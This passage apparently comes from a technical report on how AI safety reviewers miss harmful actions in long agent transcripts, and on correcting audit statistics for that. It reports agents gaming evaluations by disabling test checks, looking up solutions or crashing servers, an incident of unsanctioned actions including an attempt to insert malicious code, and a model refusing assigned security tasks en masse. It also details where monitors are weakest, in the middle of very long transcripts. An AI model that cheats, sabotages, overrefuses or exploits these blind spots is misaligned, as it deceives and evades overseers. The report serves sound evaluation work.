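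Recall is hard to interpret without the false positive rate, because a reviewer can miss fewer faults by flagging more runs overall. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into successful runs of a simulated support desk and gave a 14-billion-parameter reviewer only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the reviewer could not distinguish those runs from the clean ones. Its recall on these faults was still 34–76%, because it flagged the clean runs just as often.

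Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on clean runs from the flag rate on the faulty versions of the same runs. For faults that changed the task's outcome, the reviewer's recall was 84%, but the difference was only 39 percentage points. For faults that didn't change the outcome, recall was 45% and the difference was 5 points. In Martin and Roger's tests, the false positive rate was under 2%, so false positives could have inflated recall only slightly.

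The suspicion gap is a similar comparison that uses scores instead of flags, but it can hide a change in the number of flags. If every score rises by one point in long transcripts, the gap stays the same, but more innocent runs cross a fixed flagging threshold. An evaluator who uses the gap therefore also needs the two mean scores it is calculated from.

### Differences between models

Average results can also hide large differences between reviewers. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether models could detect a data leak in an AI service with several customers. A customer asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states one. The reviewer must decide whether the detail belongs to that customer or another.

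Xu chose the details at random from interchangeable values, so nothing in a single transcript indicates whose they are. The best possible result then follows from a general limit:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of innocent transcripts that the reviewer passes. Total variation distance (TV) measures how different the transcripts of leaking and non-leaking runs are. It ranges from 0, when every transcript is as likely in one kind of run as in the other, to 1, when the two kinds never produce the same transcript. Here TV is 0, so no reviewer can achieve a balanced accuracy above 50% on average. Across transcripts of 2 to 64 turns, the models' average balanced accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%.

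The task becomes solvable when the reviewer also gets a second run of the same request with different data for the other customer. Xu added a rule to block the assistant's answer if it differs between the runs and approve it otherwise. At 16 turns, seven models averaged 86.3% with the second run and the rule, but 55.9% with the second run alone.

With both, average accuracy declined smoothly as the transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns, but no individual model followed that pattern. Mistral Small 3.2 24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points, falling from nearly perfect on short transcripts to barely better than chance on long ones. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. Nothing in the two models' short-transcript results predicted the decline, so Xu concludes that evaluators must measure robustness to length separately for each model.

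That conclusion is convincing even though the test differs greatly from a normal review. The transcripts were synthetic, and the reviewer compared two of them according to a fixed rule, with almost no room to reason before answering. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also old now. A newer reviewer may not have the same weakness, but an evaluator could not rule that weakness out by testing the model on short transcripts.

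### Finding where the error occurred

In some tests, reviewers must find ordinary mistakes in real runs and say where they happened. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 transcripts in which human experts marked 841 errors. The transcripts come from GAIA, a set of research questions, and SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. The GAIA transcripts averaged about 287,000 tokens and the SWE-bench transcripts about 617,000, counted with GPT-4.1's tokenizer. Most of the errors were not safety violations. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the 841.

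Deshpande and colleagues' strictest score requires a reviewer to get both the type and the location of an error right. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 11% overall. Three of the eight models could not process the SWE-bench transcripts because the transcripts exceeded their context windows. Accuracy at locating errors was also lower on longer inputs, with a rank correlation of −0.51. But the researchers did not test the same transcript at different lengths, and longer runs may contain harder errors.

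*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each model read the whole transcript in a single request.

| Reviewer | Type and location correct, GAIA | Type and location correct, SWE-bench | SWE-bench transcripts left out because of overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025 result) | 18.3% | 5.0% | Not reported |
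| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 1.4% | 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.7% | 0.3% | 25.8% |

Models released a year later did no better, at least with this method. They named the kinds of error in a transcript more accurately than they located them. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 scored 0.50 out of 1 for naming error types, but only 7% of the locations it gave were right. When it judged each step separately in Madvil and colleagues' system, it got both type and location right 64% of the time, so the model could recognise the errors.

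These scores have several weaknesses. The SWE-bench part contains only about 30 transcripts. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that builds evaluation tools, so they have an interest in showing that their system does better than a single request. They also criticise the benchmark's labels. In one transcript, the agent made the same faulty tool call several times, and the human experts attributed the error sometimes to the model's message and sometimes to the tool's response, so a reviewer could lose points for a reasonable answer. Madvil and colleagues define accuracy as the share of reported errors that match a label, which does not directly count errors the reviewer did not report.

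*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measured how often seven models could find the critical error in a run, using seven sets of tasks. An answer counted as correct if it named the marked step or one of the three before it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of demanding software tasks, the models succeeded in 13–26% of cases, compared with an average of 40–44% across all the sets. Six of the seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored lowest on SWE-Bench Pro. Software tasks tend to produce long runs, but they differ from the other tasks in many ways besides length.

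An AI reviewer can correctly flag a transcript but give the wrong location for the problem. A human reviewer who follows up may then read a harmless passage and dismiss the flag as a false alarm.

### How closely the tests resemble real audits

The four experiments that deliberately varied length used different material and measured false alarms in different ways.

| Test | Added material | Range of lengths | Evidence of harm | False positives |
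|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Roger | Innocent coding sessions | Up to 800,000 added tokens | One short action | Kept under 2%, not measured exactly |
| Chen and colleagues | Wikipedia text | 250 to 32,000 words | One unsafe passage | Measured at each length |
| Yang and colleagues | Email and file searches | Under 10,000 to over 50,000 tokens | One payment or several | Measured as mean scores |
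| Xu | Synthetic tool calls | 2 to 64 turns | A difference between two runs | Combined with recall |

One objection to the firewall tests is that the reviewer read several unrelated sessions joined together, which no real agent would produce. The breaks might confuse the reviewer about which task to judge. The unrelated work could also make a firewall command easier to spot than it would be among other changes to the same firewall. Recall also fell in Martin and Roger's other test set, which avoids this problem because the harmful command was part of a genuine session. The small code-audit test in *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* also suggests that it matters little whether the added text is relevant.

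Inserted actions are artificial as well. When an agent really deletes a test it cannot get to pass, the transcript usually contains several earlier failed attempts and perhaps a comment in the agent's reasoning. A command that researchers add to a finished transcript has no such history, so a reviewer has fewer chances to notice it. Recall in real audits could therefore be higher than in these tests. But an inserted action can also contain an accidental clue that makes it easier to find. In an early version of his benchmark, Xu found that the value from the other customer was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Two language models had approved the benchmark without noticing this, and three of his findings proved wrong after he fixed it.

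A more serious limitation is that none of the four experiments includes a model released since mid-2026. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra are far better at retrieval from long inputs than GPT-5.4, one of Martin and Roger's reviewers. It would be surprising if they still missed obvious commands as often as GPT-5.4 did, so the figure of 2 to 30 times should not be applied to current reviewers. Better retrieval will probably reduce misses, but only a new test with safety transcripts can show by how much.

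The experiments also provide little evidence about harm spread over a whole run. Martin and Roger inserted actions that took up a short stretch of the transcript, and they expect scattered evidence to be even harder to detect. Yang and colleagues' split payments are closer to this kind of harm, but they involve only a few transfers in transcripts that are short by the standards of coding agents.

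*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested reviewers on harmful tasks that users had divided into 3 to 13 requests. The reviewers that judged the agent's actions distinguished these runs from innocent ones with an AUC of 0.95, meaning a randomly chosen harmful run had a 95% chance of receiving a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. But every reviewer was poor at timing its first flag, which should come between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. In one set of transcripts, Pramod and colleagues placed innocent requests between the harmful ones, but they did not extend the runs to the lengths that coding agents reach.

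Xu describes a related experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026), in which an agent spread a harmful task over several changes to a software project. Reviewers that simply received more of the project's history still missed most cases. Adding a reviewer that tracked suspicious links between the changes cut the share of missed cases from 93% to 47%.

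## What a degraded reviewer does to an audit's findings

Audits usually end with a claim about many runs, such as "the agent never did this" or "model B does this less often than model A". The evidence is a count of flagged transcripts. If the reviewer's recall drops on long transcripts, the count falls just as it would if the agent had behaved better, and the results don't show which happened.

### An audit that finds nothing

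Suppose a reviewer reads 300 transcripts and flags none. The agent may still misbehave occasionally, since a rare behaviour can be absent from 300 runs by chance. Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has had no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that they use a rule the statistician Hanley published in 1983: if none of *n* patients had a given complication, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/*n*. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%.

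The rule follows from the chance of seeing no cases. If a share *p* of runs is bad, the chance that *n* runs include no bad one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. But this assumes that somebody would notice every case. A reviewer flags only some of the bad transcripts, so the chance that a run leads to a correct flag is *p* × recall, and the bound becomes

upper bound ≈ 3 / (n × recall)

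| Recall (illustrative) | Upper bound after no findings in 300 transcripts | Transcripts needed for an upper bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1% | 300 |
| 0.50 | 2% | 600 |
| 0.25 | 4% | 1,200 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 6,000 |

A single recall figure can hide low recall on some transcripts. Suppose that 200 of the 300 transcripts are short, with a recall of 0.9, and 100 are long, with a recall of 0.3. If the agent misbehaves equally often in both groups, the bound is 3 / (180 + 30), or 1.4%. Without that assumption, the long transcripts need a separate bound, which is 3 / 30, or 10%. The agent could misbehave in almost one in ten long runs, and the audit could still plausibly find nothing.

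The bound is also not an estimate of the true rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such a bound as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. They recommend combining the result with whatever else is known about the risk.

An audit that finds no misbehaviour doesn't establish that the agent behaved well, because the reviewer may have missed something. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, to the institute's knowledge, no model has cheated in its published capability results without being caught. Staff review transcripts manually to make sure of this, but they wouldn't know about any cheating they missed.

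UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 incident in which the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then examined all 122 runs of the evaluation and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The behaviour had begun three days before the alert. Nobody had set up live monitoring of these runs, so context saturation did not cause the delay. The institute is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

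### Comparing models whose runs differ in length

Lost recall can also make two models that behave equally well look different. In this illustration, both misbehave in 2% of runs, but model B works for longer and produces longer transcripts. Human reviewers have already removed any false alarms.

| | Model A (short runs) | Model B (long runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Bad runs | 100 | 100 |
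| Reviewer's recall | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Bad runs found | 90 | 45 |
| True rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Apparent rate | 1.8% | 0.9% |

Model B looks twice as safe, and collecting more data makes this mistake more convincing. With 1,000 runs per model, the reviewer would find 18 and 9 bad runs, a gap that could still be due to chance (p = 0.08). With 5,000 runs each, chance is a very unlikely explanation (p = 0.0001), and the evaluator may confidently conclude that model B behaves better.

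Transcript length is a confounder here because it differs between the models and also affects how many bad runs the reviewer finds. The same problem arises when a developer compares a new model with its predecessor. If the new model works for longer, it may appear safer for that reason alone.

A reviewer that becomes more suspicious as transcripts grow would have the opposite effect. Suppose recall is 0.9 for both models, but the false positive rate is 1% on short transcripts and 5% on long ones. Without human checks, the reviewer would flag 2.8% of model A's runs and 6.7% of model B's, so model B would look more than twice as dangerous.

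Evaluators can limit the comparison to transcripts of similar length, but this may introduce a different bias. Long runs may be normal for model B but occur with model A only when it is stuck. Stuck agents may behave differently, so the comparison should also match transcripts by task and outcome. Long runs also give an agent more opportunities to misbehave, so adjusting for length could remove a real difference in risk.

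UK AISI compared how often models try to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. All of them did so in some runs, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute treats the rates as lower bounds because its reviewer may have missed cases. Lower bounds alone do not establish which of two models cheats more, because the evaluator also needs to know that the reviewer's recall was similar for both.

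Missed cheating can also distort estimates of what a model can do. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted detected cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted the same runs as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. Any cheating that its reviewers missed would count as success under both methods and raise both estimates.

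### Correcting the observed rate

An evaluator who knows a reviewer's error rates can work back from the share of transcripts it flags to the true rate. This requires recall and specificity, the share of innocent transcripts that the reviewer passes. Specificity equals 1 minus the false positive rate. The flagged transcripts consist of bad ones that the reviewer caught and innocent ones that it flagged by mistake:

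apparent rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the following illustration, an evaluator applies it separately to short and long transcripts from the same agent.

| | Short transcripts | Long transcripts |
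|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged | 188 | 186 |
| Apparent rate | 3.76% | 3.72% |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Corrected rate | 2.0% | 4.0% |

For the long transcripts, the calculation is (0.0372 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.45 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0172 / 0.43 = 0.04. The reviewer flagged almost the same share of both groups, but the agent misbehaved twice as often in long runs. Using the short-transcript recall for both groups would have given a corrected rate of 1.95% for the long ones, and the difference would have disappeared.

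The corrected rate is sensitive to the assumed specificity when misbehaviour is rare. If the specificity on long transcripts is 0.97 instead of 0.98, the corrected rate drops from 4.0% to 1.7%. At 0.96 it is −0.7%, which is impossible. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a result below 0 or above 1 means the assumed error rates do not fit the data. The formula fails when recall and specificity add up to 1, because the reviewer then flags bad and innocent transcripts equally often.

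Edwards and colleagues also apply the correction to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% of whom tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which researchers had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

Human checks can remove much of this problem. If people examine every flag and correctly discard the false alarms, specificity is effectively 1, and the true rate is the confirmed rate divided by recall. In the illustration, they would confirm 90 of the 186 flags on long transcripts, or 1.8% of the 5,000 transcripts, and dividing that by the recall of 0.45 again gives 4%. This correction still requires an accurate estimate of recall. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025)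 provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. In one of its examples, it took about 200 human-labelled items to make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points, and an interval of that width would be far too wide for a true rate of 2% or 4%.

The error rates must also apply to the transcripts in the audit. Lee and colleagues show that the correction can still work when the mix of cases differs, as long as the reviewer's verdicts depend only on whether a case is truly good or bad. Context saturation breaks this condition because the reviewer may flag a harmful action in a short transcript but miss the same action in a long one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states a similar assumption. It measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and assumed that they held for all 65,704 pairs in the study.

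Applying the same correction to two models' scores can make a comparison worse if the grader's error rates differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a language model to grade two others on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but scored 12.7 points lower on the grader's raw verdicts. Correcting both models with one set of error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33.0 points, because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. With separate error rates, the same formula gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model was better. Fiedler did not study length, but a reviewer whose recall differs between short and long runs creates the same mismatch.

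Even a perfect correction recovers only the rate of bad transcripts. In the illustration, the evaluator learns that about 200 of the long transcripts are bad, but the reviewer has found only 90 of them. The other 110 remain unidentified among the transcripts it passed.

### Why rerunning the reviewer may not help

Running the reviewer again may find the bad transcripts it missed, depending on why it missed them. In this illustration, a single run finds 50 of 100 bad transcripts, and the evaluator counts a transcript as flagged if any run flags it.

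| Pattern of errors | Found after one run | Found after five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each run has a separate 50% chance of catching each transcript | 50 | 97 |
| Every run catches the same 50 transcripts | 50 | 50 |
| Every run catches 40, every run misses 40, and the other 20 vary by chance | 50 | 59 |

Rerunning the reviewer removes errors that vary by chance, but not those that all runs share. Long transcripts are likely to produce shared errors because the model, its instructions and the transcript are the same in every run. In the 600,000-token example, the agent's deletion of a test is always at token 410,000, surrounded by the same routine output.

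Agreement between runs can create false confidence in a reviewer. If every run catches the same 50 of 100 bad transcripts, the verdicts are perfectly consistent, but half the bad transcripts are missed. Dubois and colleagues recommend reruns as a consistency check because inconsistent verdicts point to a problem with the reviewer or its instructions.

Using several different models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes with the formula

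effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern, in which ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. An evaluator who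 picks the best available models as reviewers may therefore get less independence than expected. None of these studies tested long transcripts, so the correlation on them could be higher or lower.

### Refusals behind low scores

A UK AISI study of 6,390 transcripts showed how much a score can leave out. Nine models from two developers each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Judging by their scores, the models were improving steadily, and the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

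But about 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually submitted as answers. It used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scores counted these refusals as failures, and the institute concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused. Three other models tended to stop working partway through, asking for help or declaring the task impossible.

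A reviewer that misses refusals would count them as failed attempts, making the model look less capable than it is. Suppose that a model solves 20 of 100 tasks and refuses 30. Its success rate on the 70 genuine attempts is 29%. If the reviewer found only half of the refusals, 85 attempts would appear genuine and the estimated success rate would fall to 24%.

B4's refusals were easy to find because they filled whole transcripts. They stood out in a chart of transcript lengths, and a keyword search confirmed the pattern. Neither method would reveal a single false statement in a long run. Most transcripts with fewer than 100 messages were successes, so an evaluator studying why agents failed has to examine the longer ones, where a reviewer is more likely to miss something.

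UK AISI's reviewer, GPT-4.1, was more reliable when reading one message at a time than when reading entire transcripts. The institute only spot-checked GPT-4.1's verdicts and recommends statistical validation in future. Without a known recall, the reviewer's percentages measure how often it detected a behaviour, which may differ from how often the behaviour occurred.

### Cheating behind high scores

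Cheating, by contrast, raises a model's scores and makes it look more capable. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, used AI reviewers to search its old transcripts for cheating. The paper defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. The automatic scoring had counted all the cases below as successes.

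| Test | What the agents did | Share of transcripts, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looked up solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Consulted a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code or added logic to satisfy the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server without using the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

Human reviewers confirmed every case, but CAISI notes that its AI reviewers may have missed others. If they had found only half the cases on CVE-Bench, for example, the true rate of cheating would have been 9.6%. Cheating also inflated some models' scores more than others'. Three of the four Cybench cases came from GPT-5, and all five cases of disabled checks or added logic came from o4-mini. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were far more common. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess the answer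 to at least one Cybench task, though none succeeded.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. If 0.3% of transcripts contain the behaviour, a random sample of 50 has an 86% chance of including none of them, even if the person reading the sample never makes a mistake. This is a good reason to have AI reviewers read every transcript. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, then checked the flags manually and refined the reviewers' instructions. It found the reviewers more reliable when they were given the intended solution to each task. It also combines the scores of several reviewers to even out occasional errors.

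In response to the findings, CAISI moved its coding evaluations offline, restricted internet access in cybersecurity evaluations and rewrote unclear rules. If its reviewers had missed these cases, the loopholes would have stayed open and could have inflated the scores of later models too.

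## Testing how long a transcript a reviewer can handle

An evaluator who knows how much recall a reviewer loses on long transcripts can correct an audit's findings, but it is safer not to give the reviewer transcripts that long. To do this, the evaluator needs to know the reviewer's working length, which is the longest input at which a test has shown the reviewer to be accurate enough for the audit. The working length can be much shorter than the context window, and it depends on the model, the question, the prompt and the kind of transcript.

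Some researchers have found a length limit by trial and error. *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (2024) describes a system in which Claude 3 Opus assigned each sentence of a negotiation to a category. The model handled only about 100 sentences well, so the software split longer transcripts. Trial and error worked because some mistakes were easy to see, such as the sentences an earlier model had skipped. A harmful action that a safety reviewer overlooks is not visible in this way, so testing the reviewer requires transcripts with known answers.

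### Fixing the question and collecting known cases

The evaluator first fixes the question, the prompt, the model and its reasoning settings, because changing any of them may change the result. The evaluator also has to set the required recall and false positive rate before testing. Otherwise, they may be tempted to choose whatever length limit lets them use the transcripts they already have.

Most existing collections of labelled transcripts are too short for this test. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) used 300 runs from SHADE-Arena, a test in which some agents complete a hidden side task. Half the runs were innocent, and the median length was 27,800 tokens. To test a reviewer at 500,000 tokens, an evaluator has to lengthen such transcripts or insert known actions into long ones from real work.

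Long transcripts from real work are the better starting point, but nobody can be sure that a 500,000-token run is innocent. If the agent did something harmful that no one noticed, a correct flag will count as a false positive. A person should therefore check every flag on a supposedly innocent transcript before the evaluator calculates any rates.

### Building matched pairs

Each test case should consist of two versions of the same run that differ only in the behaviour at issue. There are several ways to make them:

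- **Branching.** *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) contains 108 pairs in which both runs start from the same task and environment, share their early steps and diverge at a marked step. The harmful and innocent runs have 531 steps each in total, so length does not give the answer away. At about five steps per run they are far too short for a length test, but the method would also work on longer runs.
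- **Editing and replaying.** Mohammadi changed a correct run at one step and replayed the edited run in a fresh environment, so that every tool output fits the change. This matters when the action has consequences. If an evaluator inserts the deletion of a test into a finished transcript, later reports will still list that test.
- **Removing.** *AgentVidBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about videos, removes the tool calls that produced a piece of evidence, their results and every later mention. An evaluator can turn a bad run into an innocent one in the same way.

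One of Mohammadi's reviewers, a model with 8 billion parameters, shows why the innocent versions are essential. It had a recall of 99% and named the correct step in 222 of its 297 detections, but it also flagged all 100 innocent runs, so its verdicts didn't help tell guilty runs from innocent ones.

### Varying length and position separately

Adding text to a transcript changes both its length and the position of the evidence. Suppose a harmful action is in the middle of a 50,000-token transcript, and the tester adds 400,000 tokens of innocent work. The action ends up 94% of the way through if all the new text goes before the transcript, 6% if it all goes after, and still in the middle if half goes on each side. The tester needs all three versions at every length to separate the effect of length from the effect of position.

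The test also has to include transcripts as long as those in the audit. Zhang and colleagues placed meaningless text before exam questions and found that the questions affected by 10 added tokens were mostly different from those affected by 10,000. The correlation between the effects at the two lengths was only 0.08 for GPT-5.4 and 0.24 for GPT-5.5. So a reviewer that handles a case well in a slightly longer transcript may still fail on it in a much longer one.

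### How many cases to test

If a reviewer catches a share *p* of *n* harmful transcripts, the 95% interval around its recall is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 harmful transcripts and a recall of 0.9, this gives a margin of ±0.059, or about 6 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many harmful transcripts.

Comparing two lengths takes more cases than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 0.9 to 0.8, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 200 harmful transcripts at each length:

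n ≈ (1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.1² ≈ 199

Fewer cases may be enough if the same cases appear at both lengths. For example, if the reviewer catches 12% of cases only in the short version and 2% only in the long one, about 110 cases are enough.

Measuring the false positive rate also takes a large sample, because false positives should be rare. Mohammadi's best reviewer flagged none of 100 innocent runs, but the 95% interval for its false positive rate extended to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, between 55% and 100% of that reviewer's flags would be correct. That range is too wide to decide whether to rely on the reviewer.

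The cases must also differ from one another. One of the faults Mohammadi tested was an invented promise at the end of the agent's reply, but the 50 examples used only four sentences. The best reviewer caught one of these sentences in all 8 of its cases and the other three in only 1 of 42. Its 18% recall therefore mostly reflected how often that one sentence appeared in the test.

### Setting the limit

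In this invented example, an audit needs recall of at least 80% and a false positive rate of at most 5%. The evaluator tests 200 matched pairs at each combination of length and position. A length passes only if the whole 95% interval meets the requirement at every position.

| Transcript length (tokens) | Recall, action near the start | Recall, action in the middle | Recall, action near the end | Highest false positive rate at any position |
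|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 94% | 93% | 95% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 93% | 90% | 94% | 1.0% |
| 200,000 | 92% | 87% | 94% | 1.5% |
| 400,000 | 88% | 78% | 93% | 2.0% |
| 800,000 | 79% | 55% | 90% | 6.5% |

At 200,000 tokens, the lowest recall is 87%, with an interval from 82% to 91%. The false positive rate is 1.5%, and the upper end of its interval is 4.3%. Both meet the requirement. At 400,000 tokens, recall in the middle of the transcript is 78%, with an interval from 72% to 83%, which does not meet the requirement. The working length is therefore 200,000 tokens. The reviewer might also meet the requirement at 300,000 tokens, but the evaluator would have to test that length before relying on it.

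Averaging recall over positions would have led to a different decision. The average at 400,000 tokens is 86%, which looks safe, but the reviewer misses more than a fifth of the actions in the middle of the transcript.

The full test involves 6,000 readings and 1.83 billion tokens, which would cost about $14,600 at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens. A pilot with 20 pairs per combination would cost a tenth of that and would probably reveal the collapse at 800,000 tokens. The evaluator could then run the full sample only at 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, reducing the total to about $7,200.

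If the reviewer returns scores, the evaluator must also choose a threshold for flagging transcripts. Pramod and colleagues compare reviewers by their recall when the false positive rate is below 10%. Applying the same limit at each transcript length makes recall comparable across lengths, but each length may then need its own threshold, which the audit must also use. If the audit will use a single threshold for all lengths, the test should too.

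### When to repeat the test

A working length applies only to the set-up that the evaluator tested. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to revalidate the whole set-up when they change the model, because models can respond differently to the same prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six reviewing methods across five models on 931 runs of phone-operating agents and found that no method was always best, which supports this advice.

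Updating the software that runs the model can also change a reviewer's verdicts. Mohammadi repeated a test with the same model after such an update. A reviewer that read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply gave the same verdict on 289 of 400 runs, compared with 392 for a reviewer that saw every step. Verdicts seem most likely to change when the reviewer has little evidence, and the same may be true when a reviewer has lost track of a long transcript.

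After an update, rerunning a small fixed set of pairs near the working length is enough to reveal large changes, so an evaluator doesn't have to repeat the full test every time. A new agent is another reason to retest, since its transcripts may contain different kinds of tool output.

### Checking the reviewer against human labels

Inserted actions show whether a reviewer finds the behaviour an evaluator thought of. People have to label some of the audit's own transcripts to find out how well the reviewer does on real behaviour. Dubois and colleagues recommend running the reviewer, having people label a sample of the results, and comparing their labels with the reviewer's verdicts.

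They advise a stratified sample, which draws separately from different groups so that each is represented. The groups should cover passed and failed tasks, certain and uncertain verdicts, and every category the reviewer can assign. Transcript length isn't among them, although Dubois and colleagues list its effect on reliability as an open question. Tests on long transcripts should add it, because a sample in which nine out of ten transcripts are short gives little evidence about how the reviewer handles long ones.

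The people who label the sample should not know the reviewer's verdicts or what result the researchers expect. One careful person is enough to label objective facts, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but judgements need several people. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two people independently chose the better of two agent runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.86 for safety refusals but 0.71 for complex planning.

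The sample must include transcripts that the reviewer did not flag, because misses can only be found there. In the study of real coding sessions, Zhang tried out the review instructions on 100 random runs, checked some of the cases flagged as severe and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. A second model then tried to refute every severe flag. This second check removes false alarms but cannot find problems in sessions that the first reviewer did not flag.

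When misbehaviour is rare, a sample of unflagged transcripts may contain no misses. If a reviewer has passed 935 transcripts and 4 of them are bad, a random sample of 100 has only a 36% chance of including any of the 4. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader reviewer that flags too much, then labelling the transcripts it flags. This makes rare cases easier to collect, but it will not find those that both reviewers miss.

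Dubois and colleagues validated their refusal reviewer on 400 transcripts, a quarter of their data. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.998 out of 1. They still found a gap in their definition of refusal, because some agents gave up by claiming that a task was impossible. They don't know how large such a sample should be in general. The score is also a poor guide to performance on harder questions, since a refusal is usually easier to find than a single deleted test.

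### How a test can mislead

A test that pads transcripts with text unlike real work may misjudge how long a transcript the reviewer can handle. Zhang and colleagues compared random words, web pages and earlier exam questions as padding. Which questions became harder depended partly on the type of padding, with correlations between types averaging 0.37 on one exam and 0.24 on another. Earlier exam questions, which most resembled the task, changed the answers most. In a safety test, innocent work by the same agent on similar tasks is therefore better padding than web pages or random words.

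The inserted action can also be too easy to recognise. Chroma criticises standard needle tests because the question often repeats words from the passage the model has to find. Martin and Roger found a related problem in *Classifier context rot* when they trained GPT-4.1 on one-line harmful commands inserted into real transcripts. The model improved greatly on a test with similar commands but showed no statistically significant gain on the lengthened firewall transcripts. They suspect it had mainly become better at noticing commands that looked out of place.

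Natural misbehaviour may be harder to detect than inserted faults. Mohammadi's step-by-step reviewer caught 44 of 50 inserted faults in which the agent stopped too early, but only 6 of the 13 runs in which a model doing the task stopped too early on its own. In the other seven, the agent ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, which the inserted faults never did. Thirteen runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large enough that recall on inserted faults doesn't reliably predict recall on natural ones.

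Hidden regularities can have the opposite effect and let a reviewer succeed without understanding the case. In the early version of Xu's data-leak benchmark, which two language models had approved, the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs.

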